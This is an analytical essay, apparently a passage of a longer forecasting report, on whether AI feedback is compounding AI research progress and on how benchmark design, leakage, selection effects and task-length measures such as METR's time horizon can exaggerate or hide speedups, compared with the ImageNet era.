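In the following example, which uses invented numbers, whether progress compounds depends only on the supply of chips. Suppose that a new method makes models 10% better by some measure, and that this increases research labour by 12%. With experiment compute held fixed and the exponent of 0.55, research effort rises by about 6.6%. If each 1% of extra effort yields 1.2% of improvement, models improve by a further 7.9%. This second gain is 79% of the first, a return of 0.79. Each later gain is also 79% of the one before, so the gains gradually die away.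 If experiment compute grew along with labour, effort would rise by the full 12% and models would improve by a further 14.4%. The return would then be 1.44, and each gain would be larger than the last.

The next table applies the same idea to yearly progress on an index. People and ordinary growth in compute add 10 points a year, and AI feedback adds the previous year's gain multiplied by the return. Only new AI help counts, because a constant amount would not sustain the faster pace.

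| Return | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 a year |
| 0.5 | 10 | 15 | 17.5 | 18.8 | 20 a year |
| 0.9 | 10 | 19 | 27.1 | 34.4 | 100 a year |
| 1.0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | Keeps rising |
| 1.2 | 10 | 22 | 36.4 | 53.7 | Keeps rising ever faster |

If the return is below 1, the yearly gain eventually settles at 10 ÷ (1 − return). AI feedback then produces a faster steady trend, and the precedent of 2012–2016 holds. A return of 0.5 eventually doubles the yearly gain, the same increase that METR estimates for Anthropic. But a return of 1.0 also doubles it by the second year, and a return of 0.9 nearly does. A single estimate that the pace has doubled therefore can't show whether the acceleration is almost over or has just begun.

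In the row for 0.9, progress settles at ten times the old pace, but only after decades. Until well into that period, it looks much like compounding acceleration, and AI might automate all of AI research in the meantime. The return would have to be well below 1 for the precedent to be a useful guide to the next few years.

METR's assessment led Davidson to raise his estimate of every part of the loop. He now thinks better models add far more research labour than he had believed, because Anthropic seems to have gained so much labour from about two years' worth of ordinary progress on the index. He changed his mind less about how much extra labour helps when compute is limited. The assessment counts against the extreme view that more labour is nearly useless unless training compute also grows faster. It doesn't rule out that a shortage of compute will eventually cap progress at several times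 today's pace. METR saw no sign of significant bottlenecks over the next twelve months, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of several specific ones.

Davidson also argues that even if AI did not cause the acceleration, the acceleration strengthens a different part of the loop. If progress doubled without much more labour, research effort must yield more improvement than people had thought, unless hiring or experiment compute also grew faster. The argument seems to need another exception for nostalgebraist's explanation. If Anthropic's gains came from expanding reinforcement learning, which a company can do only once, they are weak evidence of what further research effort will yield.

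Theories of runaway progress usually consider a later stage, when AI does all the research and the supply of computing power hardly grows. The result then depends on a number called r:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth rate of research inputs

Algorithmic efficiency measures how much less compute a developer needs to reach the same performance. Let r be the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months, and research goes twice as fast after each doubling. If r is 1, every later doubling also takes 12 months. If r is 0.5, the next two take 24 and 48 months, and progress keeps slowing. If r is 2, they take about 8.5 and 6 months, and progress keeps accelerating until something this calculation leaves out stops it.

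Past data may overstate r. Davidson explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) that many methods work better at larger scale. A mixture of experts, for example, uses only part of a network for each piece of text. In his hypothetical example, this makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a very large one 4 times as efficient. Some of the measured gain from such a method therefore comes from the growth in compute since its discovery. If compute stopped growing, that source of gains would disappear.

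A company could correct for this by training a small model with its newest methods and last year's compute. In Davidson's example, the usual calculation gives a yearly efficiency gain of about 3.3 times and the corrected one gives 2.5. A correction of this size would reduce r by about a quarter, enough to turn 1.2 into 0.9 and reverse the prediction, though Davidson considers the effect minor. He wants companies to publish the data needed for the correction. He thinks the recent evidence is a real but not overwhelming reason to expect accelerating progress, and he is less confident than the forecasters who moved their dates to 2027.

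A second year of data from Anthropic would help distinguish these possibilities more than further analysis of the first year. In the simple model, if the pace has settled, it would still be about twice the old pace in late 2027, while a return of 1 would bring it to about three times the old pace. The difference could appear sooner, because the one-year delay in the simple model is arbitrary and new AI models come out every few months. Anthropic's experiment compute would also need to be public, because a company that triples its pace by buying far more chips can't repeat that for long. A slower pace would be ambiguous too, since gains from reinforcement learning could be running out while AI feedback was getting stronger.

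## How progress was measured then and now

The ImageNet organisers scored every labelling program from 2012 to 2017 on the same photographs, while people who track general models have to change tests every year or two. Scores on a fixed test tend to understate progress late in a speedup because they have little room left to rise, and changing tests can make steady progress look like a speedup. Both errors exaggerate the contrast between the early period, when the pace of progress settled, and the recent one, when it hasn't, so part of that contrast may come from the measurements.

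### One fixed test

ImageNet teams trained their programs on 1.2 million labelled photographs and tested them on another 100,000, whose labels the organisers kept secret. A team uploaded its program's answers to a server, which returned the error rate. The organisers allowed only two submissions a week, because a team that tested hundreds of slightly different programs could pick one that happened to suit those photographs.

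In 2015 the organisers found that a team at the Chinese company Baidu had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions in under six months. Baidu had reported an error rate of 4.58%, against a previous record of 4.82%. The organisers barred the company from the server for a year, and Baidu dismissed the team's leader. The breach could have decided who held the record, but it could account for little of the overall progress. On 100,000 photographs, chance typically shifts an error rate of this size by about 0.07 percentage points. If the errors of 200 equally good programs were independent, the best of them would look about 0.18 points better than it was. That is most of Baidu's lead over the previous record, but a tiny part of the fall from 16.4% to 3.57% between 2012 and 2015.

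Because the contest was held once a year, a year of improvements by every team became public at once, so a speedup could look more abrupt than it was. Competition for records had the opposite effect. In *Researcher incentives cause smoother progress on benchmarks*, Greenblatt argues that researchers often stop improving a system once it beats the record. His example is batch normalization, which keeps the numbers inside a network within a convenient range during training. He considers it a large advance because later networks would do much worse without it, yet the paper that introduced it lowered the record only from 4.94% to 4.82%. If he is right, much of the benefit showed up later, in other people's networks. This kind of competition hides jumps by spreading them out, but it doesn't change the total gain over several years. Greenblatt thinks ResNet, the 2015 winner, was an exception because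 beating the record by a lot was easy.

Wrong labels matter more to whether progress slowed. In 2021 Curtis Northcutt and colleagues estimated that about 6% of the labels were wrong in a second set of ImageNet photographs, which the organisers had published for practice. The contest allowed five guesses per photograph, which made it more forgiving, but some errors must have remained that no program could remove. If those errors made up one percentage point of every error rate, winners cut the removable errors by 45% a year from 2012 to 2015 and by 30% a year in 2016 and 2017. Progress still slowed, but by less than in the unadjusted figures, which are 40% and 21%.

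In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues tested the networks on 10,000 new photographs, collected by the same procedure as the old ones. The networks scored 11 to 14 points lower on the new photographs, but their ranking barely changed, and each point gained on the old photographs went with slightly more than one point on the new ones. If researchers had merely been fitting the quirks of the old test, the newer networks should have lost the most. The new photographs were probably just harder, and the speedup in labelling was real.

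In 2020, Lucas Beyer and colleagues at Google instead gave the old practice photographs better labels. Recent networks had improved less when scored against the new labels than against the old ones, so some late progress came from learning the original labellers' habits. The best networks' answers matched the new labels more often than the original labels did. The contest had ended by then, and the test could measure almost no further progress.

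### Tests chosen because models fail them

General models make tests obsolete faster. Kaliaperumal (2026), in *From BERT to Frontier Agents*, finds that GLUE, a set of language tasks from 2018, stayed useful for about two years and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, for about four. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on fixing reported problems in real software, the best score rose from 49% in October 2024 to 97% in July 2026, and Kaliaperumal estimates that the odds of success grew 5.8-fold a year.

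Developers reported some of those scores, and an independent tester reported the others. In Kaliaperumal's list, the odds implied by the best score grew 1.7-fold in the five months to April 2026, when OpenAI reported its own result for GPT-5.5. They grew 4.4-fold over the next three months, based on an independent tester's result for GPT-5.6 Sol. The change of tester may explain some of this acceleration. A developer that runs its own test can choose the tools, the settings and which results to publish. This raises its scores, but it exaggerates a speedup only if the advantage grows over time or the series switches between testers.

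The choice of questions can make benchmark scores a misleading measure of progress, even when everyone tests honestly. Benchmark writers look for questions that current models get wrong, but avoid ones that no model will solve for years. A new benchmark therefore tends to be slightly too hard for current models, which is the level of difficulty where scores are about to rise fastest. In the table below, capability grows by one unit every year. The scores follow the ECI formula, with a difficulty of −1 and a slope of 1 for the old test, and a difficulty of 3 and a slope of 2 for the new one.

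| Year | Capability | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 73% | |
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 2% |
| 2 | 2 | 95% | 12% |
| 3 | 3 | 98% | 50% |
| 4 | 4 | 99% | 88% |

Someone who followed the old test for the first year and then switched to the new one would see yearly gains of 15, 10, 38 and 38 points. Those gains look like a dramatic acceleration even though progress has not sped up.

Luck adds to the effect. Suppose a model solves 800 of 1,000 questions and fails the other 200 purely by chance. A benchmark made of those 200 questions starts with a recorded score of zero, and the next model would score about 80% on it without being any better.

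*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) was designed to collect questions that people find easy and leading models sometimes get wrong. The researchers kept a starting question only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four tries each. If failures were purely chance, a question that every model solves 95% of the time would have a 64% chance of passing that filter, because it gets 20 chances to go wrong (1 − 0.95²⁰). Real failures are only partly chance, but the calculation shows how easily a solvable question can get through. The researchers finished collecting questions in July 2026, and by November the five best models were answering 96% to 98% of them correctly. Those scores partly reflect better models and partly reflect questions that the earlier models could usually answer.

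Leaked questions can also inflate scores. ImageNet's test labels stayed on the organisers' server, but many language benchmarks are online, where developers may collect them as training text. An old test is more likely to be in a later model's training data, so leakage exaggerates progress. In 2024 researchers at Scale AI wrote new school-level problems to match GSM8K and found that several models did clearly worse on them, while the leading models did about as well as before. That resembles Recht's result and suggests that leakage was not the main reason the best scores rose on that test. Kelly and colleagues have returned to keeping test material private, publishing only 112 of their 544 questions.

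Developers can train a model for a type of question even when a test's actual questions are secret. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, when the previous record was 7.8%. On Witness, a separate puzzle test, it was level with two rivals. Kaliaperumal thinks these results are consistent with training on material similar to ARC-AGI-3. The model did get much better at one kind of puzzle, but the Witness result doesn't support a similar jump in general ability.

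### Whether the tests caused the speedup of 2024

The ECI corrects for the simplest of these illusions because it estimates a difficulty and a slope for every test. With enough overlapping results, it would recover the steady gain of one unit a year that underlies the table. But if it wrongly gave the new test a slope of 1, the same scores would imply a gain of two units a year, and progress would appear to have doubled in speed.

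One critic argued in August 2026 that an error of roughly this kind may explain the speedup of 2024. Benchmarks released since then have estimated slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones, or about twice as steep without a statistical correction that pulls the estimates closer together. Many of the new tests cover mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models do best. If the mix of tests shifts towards the strengths of the newest models, the index's single scale shifts with it, and the formula records part of that shift as higher capability.

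METR's time horizon could have the same flaw. The easiest quarter of its tasks are single actions in software work, and most of the rest are longer jobs. The critic points out that the best score began to rise faster at about 25%, roughly where the single actions end and the longer jobs begin. If a model's success rate at each step improves from 90% to 95%, its score rises by 5 points on one-step tasks, but from 35% to 60% on ten-step jobs where every step has to succeed. Steady improvement would therefore look faster once the longer jobs began to determine the score. If this explains the speedup, the ECI and the time horizon agree about 2024 because both came to depend on tests of long reasoning at about the same time. WeirdML, which has a gentler slope and no speedup, would also fit this explanation, though the critic calls the evidence far from conclusive.

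The critic also claims more broadly that no measure of AI capability has equal intervals. Nobody knows whether ten ECI points are the same amount of improvement at 130 as at 160, whereas a degree is the same amount of warming anywhere on a thermometer. The index's intervals come from the assumed S-shaped curve. The time horizon has a natural unit, but treating it as capability gives odd results. METR estimated horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for Claude Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to the horizon, that one update would have added more capability than all earlier AI research. On a logarithmic scale, it was 1.3 doublings, which is a large but believable step.

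One defense of the measures is that a scale with unequal intervals may still predict well. In Epoch AI's comparison of curves, two separate lines forecast later scores best on most measures, which is a good reason to use them for similar tests. But the comparison can't show whether the models or the tests changed in 2024, because a lasting change in the tests would also produce two lines. For the time horizon, a more direct answer is Fithian's evidence that the doubling times understate recent progress.

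A better defence would use measures that don't depend on benchmarks, but each has its own problem. Pretraining loss has a fixed unit, and at OpenAI it didn't break from its trend until 2026. This fits the critic's argument, but the loss leaves out gains from reinforcement learning, the most likely cause of a speedup in 2024. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew faster in 2025 than in 2024, but revenue also depends on prices and how quickly customers adopt the products. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes an OpenAI survey of 101 people. The median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. If 60% of a team with agents is worth the whole team without them, agents multiply the team's work by about 1.7. However, the question was hypothetical, and a single survey can't show a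 trend.

Old open problems avoid the selection effect. Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis about prime numbers in 1859, so it can't have been chosen because a recent model failed at it. Kelly and colleagues list a computer-checked proof of its generalized form among the achievements of recent AI. A change in benchmarks seems unlikely to account for such a proof. But a solved problem gives only a date, and a few dates are not enough to distinguish faster but steady progress from compounding acceleration.

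### Tests and work

Forecasters care about the time horizon because they extrapolate it to future systems. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, which made the AI 2027 forecast, as calling the time horizon "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". The extrapolation is useful only if time horizons on tests correspond to something in real work.

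Naam compared benchmark results with records of how OpenAI's and Google's models perform inside those companies. He converted the models' ECI scores into METR time horizons at 80% success, then compared these with the task lengths at which the models succeeded 80% of the time in practice. The benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as the recorded ones at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. Other figures he gives imply recorded horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

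OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports how often agents finished research tasks without human help. The last two rows of the table come from a curve like METR's, drawn through each month's two success rates.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
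| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied horizon at 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 h 13 min |
| Implied horizon at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The figures at 80% are far outside the measured range, but the October figure is close to Naam's. The table also shows that measured growth depends heavily on the chosen success rate. At 50%, the horizon doubled about every five months, which is slower than METR's 3.6 months but still fast, while at 80% it barely changed. Naam uses 80% and concludes that real progress is much slower than the forecasts, but someone who used 50% could disagree based on the same records.

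Naam responds to three objections. The first is that the ECI may be a poor basis for estimating horizons. This objection has some force because the conversion relies on a statistical relationship holding for very capable models. The second is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. That would limit what his comparison implies about the best models in the world, but it doesn't affect the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare each company's models with its own records.

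The remaining objection is that some of the recorded tasks were impossible, which could change the result a lot. METR removes flawed tasks from its tests, but a researcher may ask an agent to fix something that can't be fixed or to find an effect that doesn't exist. If 15% of OpenAI's tasks at every length were impossible, the October horizon at 80% success would be about 33 minutes on the possible tasks, rising to about 77 minutes if 30% were impossible.

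METR and OpenAI may also be measuring task length by different people's speed. METR times people new to a project, who took 5 to 18 times as long as regular staff in Kwa and colleagues' check. If OpenAI's estimates assume researchers who know their own code, its 50% horizon of 2 hours 13 minutes corresponds to 11 to 40 hours by METR's measure. The 27 hours that Kinniment and colleagues found for public models falls within that range. The same adjustment would shrink Naam's ratio of 33 to between 2 and 7. A gap in reliability would remain, but much of the headline difference could come from whose speed was used.

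OpenAI's records have their own selection problem because researchers decide what to delegate. Even if the models don't change, the success rate will rise if researchers learn to avoid hopeless requests and fall if they grow more ambitious. Success rates between August and mid-October ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Moving a tenth of all tasks from writing that code to monitoring training runs would raise the average by more than five percentage points. OpenAI warns that its figures don't isolate changes in capability.

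The companies' own conclusions also differ. OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), announced that the company had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Google's October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. Both can be true, since a system may complete some tasks that take days but fail too many short ones to be left unsupervised.

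Kelly and colleagues tested this kind of unreliability on simple questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They arranged the questions in 136 groups of four close variants. On their strictest measure, a model must answer all four variants correctly four times each. The best five models averaged 86% on that measure, compared with 96% to 98% for single answers. Visual mistakes accounted for 73% of wrong answers across the 18 models tested. When four people each tried the first question in every group, all four got it right in only 63% of the groups. The researchers didn't test whether one person would be consistent across the sixteen attempts required of a model.

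The strict measure also changes how large an improvement looks. From Claude Fable 5.1 to Claude Fable 5.2, the score for single answers rose by 8 points, while the strict score rose by 24. If evaluators switch from scoring single answers to scoring consistency as models improve, they could create another apparent speedup. If they used the strict measure throughout, they would see very little progress at first and a steep rise later.

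### What can still be compared

The sizes of the two speedups can't be compared. In ImageNet's fast years, the odds of a correct label grew about 1.75-fold a year, and on SWE-bench Verified the odds of success grew 5.8-fold. The second rate is more than three times the first on a logarithmic scale, but this doesn't show that general models improved that much faster. The same progress raises the odds faster on a steeper test, and the slopes can't be put on a common scale because no system from the first period can take a test from the second.

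Changes of pace within a single record are safer to compare, as long as the test stays the same and results can still improve. ImageNet's detection task, the CallHome speech test and Go meet these conditions fairly well. For general models, the nearest equivalents are OpenAI's pretraining loss on a fixed sample of code and groups of METR tasks that every model has attempted. A constant error in a measure has little effect on such a comparison, as ErnestScribbler showed for the time horizon.

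Researchers can also retest old systems, as Recht and colleagues did. Anyone can still download AlexNet and run it on photographs taken this year. Researchers could measure the speedup of 2024 in a similar way by testing models from before and after it on every task in a new, private set. The set would need enough easy and hard tasks to measure both the older and the newer models. But many of those models run only on their developers' computers and can be withdrawn. Kelly and colleagues used Gemini 3.5 Flash to select questions but could not evaluate it, because Google withdrew it only months later and redirected its users to a newer model.
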